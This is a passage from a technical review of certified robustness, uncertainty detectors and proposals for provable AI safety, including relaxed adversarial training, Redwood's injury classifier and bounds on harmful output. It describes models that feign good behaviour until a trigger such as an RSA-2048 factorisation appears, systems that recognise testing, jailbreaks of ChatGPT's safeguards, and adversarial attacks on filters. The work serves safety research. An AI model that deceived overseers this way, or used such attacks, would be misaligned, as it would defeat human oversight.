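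In DUE's most striking result, one Gaussian-process method scored 0.498 without a bi-Lipschitz constraint, no better than guessing, and 0.959 with it. But the unconstrained version used VGG-19, an older design without residual connections. Because the comparison changes both the architecture and the normalization, it leaves open whether the constraint caused the improvement.

The chatbot and DNA results are the best evidence for the constraint. The chatbot test used BERT, which has residual connections in every version, and adding the constraint to the Gaussian process still raised the score from 0.941 to 0.969. The theorem probably doesn't explain this gain. DUE caps each weight matrix's stretching factor at 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but the lower bound disappears once a branch's constant reaches 1. For most convolutions, DUE's program may also underestimate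 the stretching factor, so the true factor may exceed the cap. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty estimates have no guarantee and that the steps that shrink the image are not bi-Lipschitz.

Small differences between these methods mean little. SNGP scored 0.940 on the house-number test when one group ran it and 0.960 when the other did, a larger gap than DUE's lead in the first comparison. The formula for uncertainty also affects the score. Liu and colleagues used a different one and reached 0.984 on the same test.

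### Calibration when conditions change

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that detection is too easy a test. A detector can separate house numbers from animals without helping to predict when the classifier will err. In most applications, conditions change gradually, and uncertainty ought to rise as errors become more common. They tested this on increasingly corrupted images and on street scenes, some from a driving simulator, in which the network had to label every pixel. For many of these methods, uncertainty tracked errors poorly. Some of the techniques for preventing collapse were also only weakly related to how well the detectors worked.

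Liu and colleagues later reported more favourable results. They measured the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, this gap was 0.258 for an ordinary network, 0.146 for an ensemble and 0.060 for SNGP. The two findings are compatible, because Liu and colleagues tested the class probabilities, while Postels and colleagues tested whether uncertainty estimates follow the classifier's errors. The Lipschitz constraint did not contribute to the improvement, since the Gaussian process alone reached 0.059. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, training an ordinary network on artificially altered images reduced the gap from 0.153 to 0.035, whereas SNGP reduced it to 0.099.

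### Detectors with certificates

DUQ, SNGP and DUE give no guarantee against someone who alters an unfamiliar input until it seems familiar. Two other kinds of detector do.

A signed-distance classifier has a single score F, which is positive on one side of a boundary and negative on the other. If F is 1-Lipschitz, then by the margin argument |F(x)| is at most the distance from x to the boundary. Brau and colleagues explain that if F is also smooth and its slope is exactly 1 in a region around the boundary, F is the true signed distance nearby, so the certificate |F(x)| equals the size of the smallest successful attack. Béthune and colleagues built such classifiers from 1-Lipschitz networks in 2023. When the boundary separates familiar inputs from all others and an input scores −0.5, every input within 0.5 of it is guaranteed to count as unfamiliar too.

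Bitterwolf and colleagues, and later Meinke and colleagues, worked on detectors with proven low confidence throughout a ball around an unfamiliar input. Bound propagation can supply the proof. The prediction formula above shows how to limit the work: if a detector's value for P(familiar) is at most u everywhere in the ball, then no class can receive a probability above

u + (1 − u)/K.

With ten classes and u = 0.05, the limit is 14.5%. This holds whatever the classifier outputs, so only the detector has to be small enough to certify.

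| Detector | Proved | Only measured |
|---|---|---|
| SNGP and DUE | Distance bounds for an idealised residual network | How well the trained network detects unfamiliar inputs |
| DUQ | No lower bound on distances between features | The same |
| Signed-distance classifier | The verdict cannot change within a distance of \|F(x)\| | Whether the boundary lies at the edge of the familiar data |
| Detector with certified low confidence | Confidence stays low in a ball around a given unfamiliar input | Whether it is low for other kinds of unfamiliar input |

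Like certified classifiers, these detectors can be consistently wrong. Feature collapse can make a 1-Lipschitz detector classify an unfamiliar input as familiar, and the certificate then guarantees the same error for every input within the certified radius.

### Transformers and language models

The distance theorem requires every residual branch to have a small Lipschitz constant, but standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. The theorem therefore does not cover SNGP's success with BERT, which is an empirical result.

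*Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduces LRFormer, a vision transformer designed to close this gap. LRFormer scores pairs of tokens by squared distance, as Kim and colleagues do, and divides the scores by a factor that depends on the size of the input. The paper describes LRFormer as bi-Lipschitz but derives only upper bounds. A lower bound for all inputs is impossible because LRFormer keeps LayerNorm, which maps two tokens to the same output if they differ by the same amount in every entry.

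The methods still helped in a test on small six-layer transformers trained on CIFAR-10. With images of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, the AUROC was 0.755 for an ordinary transformer, 0.828 for SNGP, 0.835 for DUE and 0.850 for LRFormer, with margins of error of up to 0.05. Starting from weights trained on ImageNet raised LRFormer's score to 0.913, a larger gain than any difference between the three methods. Broad training may therefore protect features from collapse better than these constraints do. That is encouraging for frontier models, but this test doesn't prove that their features are protected.

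Publications from 2026 still treat the approach as current. The software library *probly* (2026) includes DUQ and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU). DDU fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's features in a spectrally normalized network and treats low density as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. The introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) rates both methods' uncertainty estimates as high quality. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) is more cautious and repeats the warning from Postels and colleagues that results depend heavily on architecture and training choices.

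For text, the distance that matters is the difference in meaning. Liu and colleagues define distance awareness for language that way, but these theorems use spectral normalization to preserve ℓ2 distances between lists of numbers. They acknowledge the mismatch and prove that a bound on surface distance still implies some bound on distance in meaning if the ratio between the two is limited. But if one added word changes the meaning a hundred times more than the surface, the lower bound becomes a hundred times weaker, and it was already only 0.001 with ten layers at c = 0.5. Input-space distance therefore means very little for a language model. Distance between features can still be informative, as the chatbot test shows, but the evidence for that is empirical.

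The chatbot test also defined unfamiliar requests clearly, as those outside the 150 services BERT had learned. But a frontier model has trained on so much text that almost any request resembles something in it. Unfamiliarity is also different from danger, so a detector could miss a plain request for help with a crime, which may be very close to the training data, and flag a harmless question about a new discovery, which may be far from it.

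Distance-aware uncertainty is better suited to a smaller component with a known training set, such as a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. If a prompt's features are far from those of every prompt used to test the filter, the test results are weak evidence about how the filter will handle that prompt, and the system can refer it to a person. This would help with unusual prompts that arise by accident. But an attacker can search for wording that moves the features close to those of tested prompts, and a useful certificate against that would need a much tighter Lipschitz bound than anyone has found for a capable language model.

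## From unchanged labels to the absence of catastrophic behaviour

Robustness certificates and detectors of unfamiliar inputs both give a verdict on one input at a time. Safety researchers want a claim about everything an advanced system does. If f is the model, a norm-ball certificate at an input x proves that

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

The safety claim is that

for every input x the system may meet, f(x) is not catastrophic.

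| | Norm-ball certificate | Absence of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Those within ε of one known input | Anything that users, attackers, web pages and tools may send |
| Property | The output stays the same | The output may vary but never does extreme harm |
| Specification | One line of mathematics | A definition of catastrophe, which may depend on what the output causes |
| Length of the interaction | One answer | Up to thousands of linked actions |

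A certificate only compares a model's outputs with each other, so nobody has to decide which outputs are good. Claiming that the model is safe does require that decision, and the answer may depend on context, since the same bank transfer can be routine for one company and ruinous for another.

Adding more certificates does not turn the local claim into a global one. A CIFAR-10 picture is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, and a ball of radius 36/255 fills less than one part in 10^6,000 of the cube. Even with unlimited computing power, certified balls could not cover the whole cube unless every picture got the same label, because neighbouring balls would overlap and overlapping balls must share a label. The safety claim is easier to satisfy in this respect, because a useful model never has to do anything catastrophic, whereas a useful classifier has to change its answer somewhere.

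### What a random sample can establish

A developer could try to certify a random sample of inputs and use the results to estimate how many of all inputs lack a certificate. Suppose that all 10,000 inputs in the sample receive certificates. If a share p of all inputs cannot be certified, the chance that the sample contains none of them is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 3 inputs in 10,000 lack a certificate.

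For a system that makes a billion decisions, that limit still allows 300,000 uncertified ones. Many of these may be harmless, since a missing certificate is not a failure, but the sample doesn't show how many. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would require certifying about three billion sampled inputs without an exception. The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles the inputs the system will receive, but an attacker can choose inputs unlike those in the sample.

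Small failure rates matter more in long tasks. If an agent fails at each step with probability 0.0003, independently of the other steps, it completes 1,000 steps without a failure only 74% of the time.

The safety researcher Evan Hubinger made a related calculation in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). Suppose that a model behaves acceptably in all n training steps, and that the developer began by regarding every failure rate as equally likely. The probability of at least one unacceptable action in the next m steps is then

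m / (m + n + 1).

If the model takes as many steps in use as in training, the chance of a failure in use is about one half. Keeping it to 1% requires about 99 times as many training steps as steps in use. Far fewer training steps are enough if a disaster requires two separate failures, because a 1% chance of each failure then gives roughly a 0.01% chance of disaster. However, this assumes that the failures are independent, and a model that behaves badly on purpose could make them coincide.

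### Christiano's case for worst-case guarantees

Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, argued in 2018 that good average performance is not enough for powerful systems, because a single failure could do irreversible damage. He distinguished benign failures, in which a system handles a new situation badly, from malign failures, in which it remains competent but works towards a goal that nobody intended. He wanted worst-case guarantees only against malign failures, which he thought were rarer and easier to rule out.

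The distinction can blur when a system predicts what people want and then searches for the strategy that best fits the prediction, because a slight error in the prediction can direct the whole search towards the wrong goal. Christiano hoped to sharpen the distinction by building systems that accept correction instead of pursuing a fixed idea of what people want, but he called this hope speculative.

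He considered three methods: adversarial training, verification and transparency (examining a model's internal workings). Adversarial training cannot guarantee that every failure has been found. In his illustration, the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find, so a search would find the first 24 failures in about a year and need another year for the 25th. The failures not yet found could occur in real use at any time.

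Verification avoids the search but has a complexity problem and a specification problem. The complexity problem is that it is very hard to prove anything about a model capable of interesting computation. Christiano thought this might be manageable if developers train the model to be easy to verify and prove only an easy property that it satisfies with slack, meaning by a wide enough margin that even a loose bound can prove it. Norm-ball research supports the idea of training for verification, since Tsuzuku and colleagues' training method made a network's Lipschitz bound much tighter.

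The specification problem is that nobody knows how to write down what to verify. Christiano suggested three partial solutions:

- A slow, trusted model of a human overseer could serve as the specification. It would be too slow for everyday use, but verification could show that a faster model never does anything the slow one would call catastrophic.
- Developers could extend trust in stages. They would start with a weak model or a narrow range of questions, where guarantees are easier to get, and use many calls to each trusted model to judge a stronger successor.
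- An adversary could search a larger space than the set of real inputs, with an extended catastrophe detector judging what it finds.

Bound propagation already uses a larger space in this way. Interval arithmetic, for example, treats values that always move together as if an attacker could set each one separately. If this stronger attacker cannot change the label, no real attacker can, and this proves the label is constant without checking every input. Christiano's version would replace the formal property with a learned judgement, so its result would be statistical and not a proof in the usual sense.

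### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, supported more work on all three methods but doubted that they would provide guarantees at scale. Adversarial training has to find every way a system could fail, and he saw no strong argument that it would. Transparency might miss failures or show them in a form that people don't understand. He thought the specification problem alone was enough to rule out verification.

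Shah thought it possible in theory to use a slow overseer as the specification, but very resource-intensive. Most verification methods require a specification that can be queried quickly and without limit. He expected a worst-case guarantee to need far more queries than training does, and the ratio to grow as the environment becomes more complex.

Christiano replied that the overseer would need only somewhat more compute to run than the model itself, so using it should increase the compute needed for verification only somewhat. He also suggested that proving safety may add little to the compute needed for training if the task uses nearly all of a model's capacity, while a safe model exists close to almost any given model. Shah agreed that a large compute requirement was not certain and therefore not a clear obstruction.

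This leaves open whether avoiding catastrophe is an easy property. It seems easy for a coding assistant, which can do its work without touching a power grid. It seems much harder for a system that advises a government during a nuclear crisis, where ordinary misjudgement can be catastrophic and the dangerous decisions can't be separated from the rest of the job. Many small decisions can also go wrong in the same way, and a majority vote among copies of the model does not correct an error they all share.

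### Relaxed adversarial training

Hubinger developed Christiano's idea of the stronger adversary for a case that ordinary testing cannot cover. Suppose a model behaves well in training only to avoid correction, and plans to behave differently once it is in use. It needs a sign that training is over. Christiano's example of such a sign is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. A proposed factorisation is quick to check, but nobody has found the correct one, so no adversary can put it in a test. If someone publishes it later, the model may encounter it in use.

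Another of Hubinger's examples is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians know that RSA-2048 is not prime, so it must have a factorisation, but in 2019 nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis had a proof. An adversary therefore could not even show that an input with this sign was possible.

Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary describe a dangerous input instead of producing it. Hubinger calls the description a pseudo-input. "An input that contains a factorisation of RSA-2048" is a valid one. "An input that would make the model want to kill everyone" is not, because it assumes the failure that the adversary is supposed to find. For a description α, the training penalty is

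P(α is true of an input in use) × P(the model acts unacceptably, given α).

If a given input has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the factorisation, and the model would certainly misbehave on such an input, the penalty is one in a million. The adversary searches for the description with the largest penalty, and training changes the model to reduce that penalty.

This penalty is a lower bound on the true chance of unacceptable behaviour. A model with a thousand unrelated triggers, each with a chance of one in a million, misbehaves on about one input in a thousand. A description that covers only one of those triggers gives a penalty of about one in a million, so the adversary has to find descriptions broad enough to cover all of them.

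Nobody can measure either probability by testing, so an overseer has to estimate them. Hubinger would use an amplified version of the model as the overseer, meaning the model with extra help, including from people at first. If the model is already deceptive, its amplified version may be too, which he calls the recursion problem. To address this, he proposes overseeing the model from before it can deceive anyone and checking it often enough that it never becomes deceptive.

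Even with an honest overseer, oversight works only if the overseer's probabilities are accurate, any serious fault has a description that would convince the overseer, the adversary can find that description, and training can reach a model that satisfies the overseer. Hubinger expects meeting these conditions to depend heavily on tools for seeing what a model is computing. A norm-ball certifier avoids these difficulties because it calculates how the network behaves on inputs that nobody has produced, whereas Hubinger's overseer has to judge that behaviour.

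### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In 2022 the safety organisation Redwood Research tested how far ordinary adversarial training could go when the attacker may write anything. The project, which Christiano proposed, treated injuries to fictional characters as a stand-in for catastrophes. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler, who led the project, explains that Christiano divides the alignment problem into supervising AI systems well in general and making sure that they never fail catastrophically. The project addresses the second part.

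*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a language model with 2.7 billion parameters takes three sentences of a story and generates a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters then checks whether the new sentence introduces an injury. If the classifier rejects the sentence, the language model generates another. A catastrophic failure is a sentence that introduces an injury but that the classifier accepts.

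The group attacked the classifier in three rounds and added the successful attacks to the classifier's training data. Contractors first wrote 1,492 examples by hand. GPT-3 then paraphrased such examples to make 12,514 more. In the last round, contractors wrote 4,904 examples with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

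The finished filter rejected any sentence with an estimated chance of injury above about 0.2%, which meant rejecting about a quarter of harmless examples. Readers still preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. A story can continue in many ways, so discarding good sentences did little harm.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
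|---|---|---|
| Injurious examples missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The 2,447 injurious examples came from a random test set of 100,033. Two misses in a set of that size are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 6 in 100,000, so the test was too small to detect a modest improvement. The results do show the difference between average and worst-case reliability. Random sampling would take about 50,000 examples to find one failure, but a contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes. Adversarial training doubled that time, which would have to double about twelve more times before the average attack took a working year.

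Ziegler and colleagues presented this as exploratory work. A few months later, Redwood Research judged it more harshly in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* and expressed regret that the first announcement had been too positive. The group had aimed for a system in which it could find no failures, and it fell well short. In about 40 minutes, one researcher wrote a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%.

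A further check showed that the classifier had barely learned from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of held-out examples from the last round as harmless, although most such examples were injurious. Redwood Research suspects that much of the measured gain came from recognising quirks of the contractors' writing. It does not regard the project as proof that the method fails, because the models were small, the contractors wrote mostly borderline cases and the team updated the classifier too rarely.

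The follow-up also questions the choice of task. A classifier can miss an injury just because it doesn't understand the sentence, which makes the failure benign in Christiano's sense. Redwood Research would now choose catastrophes that require competence, such as breaking into a data centre and sending its operators false readings. A model can avoid these by not attempting them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an easy property can hold in the worst case, because recognising every possible injury is hard. It does show that slack in the task can make a filter reliable on random inputs even though it remains easy to attack.

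### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes replacing reliance on testing with a quantitative guarantee. The paper notes that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. A system can also recognise when it is being tested, or contain a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. The proposal has three components.

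| Component | Role | Counterpart in a norm-ball certificate |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts how the AI's outputs affect the world | None, because the claim ends at the output |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The label must not change |
| Verifier | Proves the specification, or a limit on the chance of violating it, relative to the world model | Bound propagation, a Lipschitz bound or smoothing |

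The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers range from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Automated attacks on a system count as levels 4 and 5, and a strong guarantee starts at level 8. A sound norm-ball certificate has the form of level 9, a proven limit on the probability of failure, but its specification is only level 3 on the scale for specifications, a hand-written rule for one limited property.

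The world model is needed because harm usually lies in an output's consequences. A proof that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would need a model of what happens when people follow the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of actions people might take and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Norm-ball certification treats pixels the same way, since the proof must hold for every small change, regardless of how likely it is.

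The proposal does not require anyone to verify the neural network, which can remain a black box if the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. Some of the suggested first applications need no general definition of harm. Examples are a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and translating a program from one language to another with a proof that both versions do the same thing.

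Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately. First, the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proven safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Second, an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and theirs makes them explicit.

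The first answer is correct but gives weak guarantees for long tasks. With ε at 0.1% and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is only 37%, and someone still has to justify the 0.1%. The second answer shows that an accurate model could exist, but not that people could inspect it. According to the paper itself, probably no model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. Researchers can already measure the error between the two in some cases, but this does not measure the error between the predictive model and the world.

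Shah's objection to specifications also applies here. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measurable stand-in for harm may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimises for it. They respond that most approaches to safety have this problem and that AI can help to draft and criticise specifications. A formal proof makes the problem more visible but does not solve it, and a proof that a system meets the wrong specification may falsely reassure people.

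### ARIA's change of direction

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple founded at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in areas such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees. The demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

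In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled its plan to fund specialised machine-learning research because frontier models had improved faster than he expected and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised plan by the programme's new director, Ammann, reports that the programme moved £18 million from that research to tools for writing and checking proofs. It also describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before.

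ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, states that events have disproved one founding hypothesis, which was that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

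Its main object is now software that AI writes, together with a proof that the software is correct. As a precedent, Ammann cites an American military programme in which formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter. Such proofs used to take experts a long time, and AI may make them much faster to produce. As it does, Ammann expects the remaining risk to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.

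None of this shows that a frontier model is safe. A verified firewall limits what a misbehaving model can break into, but not what it can persuade someone to do. The change of direction is mixed evidence about Guaranteed Safe AI, because ARIA has become more confident in machine-checked proofs but less hopeful about making them a condition of using powerful AI.

### Whether the norm-ball record counts against these plans

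The scaling record suggests a pessimistic argument that if unchanged labels are still so difficult to certify, the absence of catastrophe must be even harder to certify. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) adds that greater capability has not by itself made systems robust. Attacks work against superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero as well as against language models, so worst-case performance may continue to lag behind average performance.

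The comparison is fair for plans that require a proof about a trained network's behaviour. In those plans, the robustness claim and the safety claim both need a bound on what the network computes, but the safety claim needs a bound that covers far more inputs. The known bounds for transformers are much too loose for that.

Certified accuracy is a less fair measure of how hard it is to guarantee the absence of catastrophic behaviour. A certified classifier must give one particular label to every picture in the ball, and it has no room for error on a picture near the boundary between two classes. A model that must avoid catastrophe can nearly always refuse, ask a person or choose another harmless action. Certified accuracy is low partly because classifiers have no such alternative, since abstaining counts as a failure. Redwood Research's filter had this freedom and still failed within minutes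 under attack, so the freedom alone is not enough. But nobody has yet combined this freedom, a property that is easy for the model to satisfy, and training for verification in one capable system.

The record of norm-ball certification has almost no bearing on proofs that don't involve the network. If an agent's payment software blocks every transfer above £100, the agent cannot make a larger one through that software, regardless of its input or how its network works. The proof concerns a few lines of ordinary code and covers all inputs, which no norm-ball certificate does. Such guarantees are available now for harms that pass through a narrow, well-defined channel. Preventing harms that pass through conversation requires checking what the text means, so the verifier again needs a neural network and a proof about what that network does.

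## Provable bounds on the probability of harmful output

A language model usually picks each token at random, using probabilities that it computes. This allows a proof that the chance of a bad reply to a given prompt is at most p, whereas a norm-ball certificate proves that no input in a set changes the answer.

Let μ(y | x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x with reply y. It is the product of the probabilities of y's tokens, each given the tokens before it. The quantity to bound is

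P_bad(x) = the sum of μ(y | x) over all bad replies y.

This sum is almost never zero, because softmax gives every token, and therefore every possible reply, a nonzero probability. If P_bad(x) is at most p, the chance of at least one bad reply in n answers to the same prompt is at most n · p.

The sum has too many terms to compute directly, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 10^165 replies of 32 tokens. But computing the probability of any one reply only requires running the model normally. The method needs no Lipschitz bound for self-attention, so it works on large, unmodified transformers.

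### A model with three tokens

Suppose a model can output only "fine", "bad" or a marker that ends the reply, with probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40% at every step. A reply counts as bad if it contains "bad".

The first run of the model shows that 10% of replies start with "bad" and 40% end at once, which makes them harmless. The other 50% start with "fine" and could still turn out bad or harmless. The chance of a bad reply is therefore at least 10%, and at most 60%, which is the figure if every undecided reply turns out bad. Each further run explores part of the undecided 50%.

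| Runs of the model | Known to be bad | Known to be harmless | Undecided | Bounds on the chance of a bad reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 10% to 60% |
| 2 | 15% | 60% | 25% | 15% to 40% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 70% | 12.5% | 17.5% to 30% |
| 10 | 19.98% | 79.92% | 0.10% | 19.98% to 20.08% |

The true value is 20%. The bounds are certain at every stage because the calculation involves no sampling. In a real model, the undecided part splits into thousands of branches at each step, so a verifier has to choose which to explore.

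### BEAVER

*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) always explores the most probable unfinished reply. The user supplies a property checker, a program that labels each finished reply as acceptable or not and always gives the same reply the same label. The first version, from December 2025, also required that later tokens could never repair a violation. A ban on certain words meets this condition, but a rule that the reply must be a date such as 2024-10-15 doesn't, because "2024" alone breaks the rule and the finished date satisfies it. The revised version of November 2026 drops the requirement, but where the condition holds, the method still discards an unfinished reply as soon as it breaks the rule.

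In one of the paper's examples, a toy model answers a request to list files with a command, and the checker forbids deleting files, changing permissions or opening the password file. The search stops when no undecided reply has a probability above 8%. After eight runs, the chance of a forbidden command lies between 9% and 42%. The gap is 33 points because the 8% tolerance applies to each undecided reply, not to their total. If the program discards the delete and permission commands as soon as they appear, it needs only five runs and the lower bound rises to 17%.

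Suresh and colleagues prove that no other method that explores one unfinished reply at a time can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs than theirs. The number of runs is also limited, because at each length fewer than 1/ε unfinished replies can have a probability above ε. With ε = 0.001, 32-token replies therefore need fewer than 32,000 runs. The experiments allowed up to 2,500 runs.

The group tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined a request with a system prompt that urged the model to misbehave. A reply was bad if it

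- contained one of 3,294 email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron (replies of up to 16 tokens),
- completed a program in a way that matched a list of insecure coding patterns (32 tokens), or
- received a score of at least 0.5 from Detoxify, a neural network that detects toxic language (32 tokens).

The table gives the average bounds on the chance of a bad reply for the first and last of these tasks.

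| Model | Leaked address | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% to 48.7% | 9.2% to 31.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.4% to 47.3% | 68.3% to 96.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.7% to 53.0% | 60.6% to 99.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 51.4% to 53.4% | 21.4% to 43.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47.7% to 49.0% | 76.3% to 97.8% |

The bounds are tight for email addresses because a few replies account for most of the probability. Toxic text can take many forms, so much of the probability stays undecided. More computation narrows the gap between the upper and lower bounds, but slowly. For Qwen3-4B, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 cut the average gap on the coding task from 39 points to 15 but took 28 times as many runs. On toxicity, the gap fell from 27 points to 18 with 50 times as many runs.

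The paper calls a prompt risky if the chance of a bad reply is provably above 10%, and safe if that chance is provably no higher than about 10%. BEAVER found 279 of the 300 toxicity prompts risky for Llama-3.3-70B. A verifier that sampled complete replies and added up their probabilities proved only 34 prompts risky on the same budget, because each sample requires generating a full reply and repeated replies add no information. For Qwen3-4B, BEAVER found 54 prompts risky and 142 safe.

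A standard that accepts one toxic reply in ten is far too loose for serious harms. Proving that the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million would require an undecided share below that. The smallest average share in the table is 0.4%, for email addresses, and even the longest runs with Qwen3-4B left 15% undecided on coding and 18% on toxicity. Even refusals are hard to certify. In 301 cases where a reasoning model had decided, before answering, to refuse a request for toxic text, BEAVER certified only one answer as safe, because a refusal can be worded in so many ways that the probability of each wording falls below the tolerance. BEAVER is therefore much better at proving that a model is dangerous than at proving that it is safe.

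The bounds apply to the model's unadjusted probabilities, so a service that samples in another way needs a new calculation. Rounding is again a problem, as Suresh and colleagues report that the probabilities varied slightly from one run to the next.

### Searching for rare harm

When harmful replies are very rare, nearly all of the most probable replies are harmless, so exploring those first finds little harm. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, direct the search towards harmful replies instead. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt from an unrestricted model and compute the average difference between the two groups' activations. The search favours fairly probable unfinished replies whose activations point in the harmful direction. Whenever the checker labels one of these harmful, the program adds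 its exact probability to a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply.

The harmful direction is a heuristic, and a bad one would lead the search to fewer harmful replies, making the lower bound smaller than it could be but still valid. The published pseudocode has a more serious flaw, since its final phase never removes a harmful reply after counting it. A program that followed it literally could count some probability twice and report a lower bound above the true value. Removing each reply after counting it would fix this.

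The upper bound comes from ordinary sampling. If n sampled replies are all harmless, then with 95% confidence the chance of harm is at most

1 − 0.025^(1/n).

Sampling and search each had a budget of 1,000 tokens. None of the replies sampled from Llama 3.2 3B to one dangerous request was harmful, which gave an upper bound of 5.2% on the probability of a harmful reply. The search proved a lower bound of about 1 in 2.4 million. For Microsoft's Phi-4, on a similar request, the upper bound was 26% and the lower bound about 2 in 100 trillion. The formula implies that the Phi-4 sample contained only about 12 replies. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million would require about 3.7 million sampled replies, all of them harmless.

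Nazeri and colleagues can thus prove that a rare harm is possible, but the gap between their bounds is very large. Suresh and colleagues built their own version of the method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. For toxicity with Gemma-3-12B, they proved 20 prompts risky using their version and 47 using BEAVER. However, that comparison uses the 10% threshold, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their method for much smaller probabilities.

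### A bound on average risk

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) bounds the risk of a whole system that includes a guardrail, a second model that scores text for harm. The guardrail checks a reply each time the main model completes a claim, usually a sentence. If the score is too high, the system deletes the claim and generates another. If the replacements keep scoring too high, the system disturbs the main model's stored internal values to get more varied text.

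To certify the system, the group runs it on a set of calibration prompts and averages the guardrail's risk scores. A statistical inequality then gives an upper bound on the true average. For example, an average score of 5% on 100 prompts gives a bound of about 12% at 95% confidence, while the same average on 10,000 prompts gives about 5.5%. The method needs only the system's outputs, so it also works for models whose internals are secret.

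The proof bounds only the average risk over prompts like those in the calibration set, although the paper presents the bound as a limit on the risk of an individual reply. If one reply in twenty has a risk score of 100% and the rest have 0%, the average is 5%. A 12% bound on the average is then correct, even though the risky replies far exceed it.

In tests on two collections of harmful requests, with suffixes optimised to break the models' safeguards, the guarded system had lower average risk than five alternatives, and its measured risk stayed below the bound. But the same guardrail filters the replies and scores them, so a harmful sentence that it misclassifies as safe passes the filter and lowers the measured risk. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends on the guardrail's quality and may fail when users or attackers send new kinds of prompts.

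### Certainty and the judge of harm

| Bound | Certainty | Judge of harm | Prompts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAVER, both bounds | Deterministic | Fixed rules for addresses and code, a neural network for toxicity | One |
| Nazeri and colleagues, lower bound | Deterministic | Mostly word lists | One |
| Nazeri and colleagues, upper bound | 95% confidence | Mostly word lists | One |
| *C-SafeGen*, upper bound on the average | High confidence, at a level the user chooses | A neural network | Those that resemble the calibration set |

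A deterministic bound is not necessarily stronger evidence about harm. BEAVER's toxicity results hold with certainty, but they concern what Detoxify would label toxic, and Detoxify can be wrong. In an earlier test on 318 prompts, the exact cutoff mattered little. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the number of risky prompts for Gemma-3-12B only from 251 to 242, but this does not show that the scores match human judgement. Fixed rules avoid this uncertainty, but they measure something narrower, so the specification problem remains. A reply can name a forbidden ingredient in a warning, or give dangerous instructions without using any listed word.

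### Verifying a guardrail's last layer

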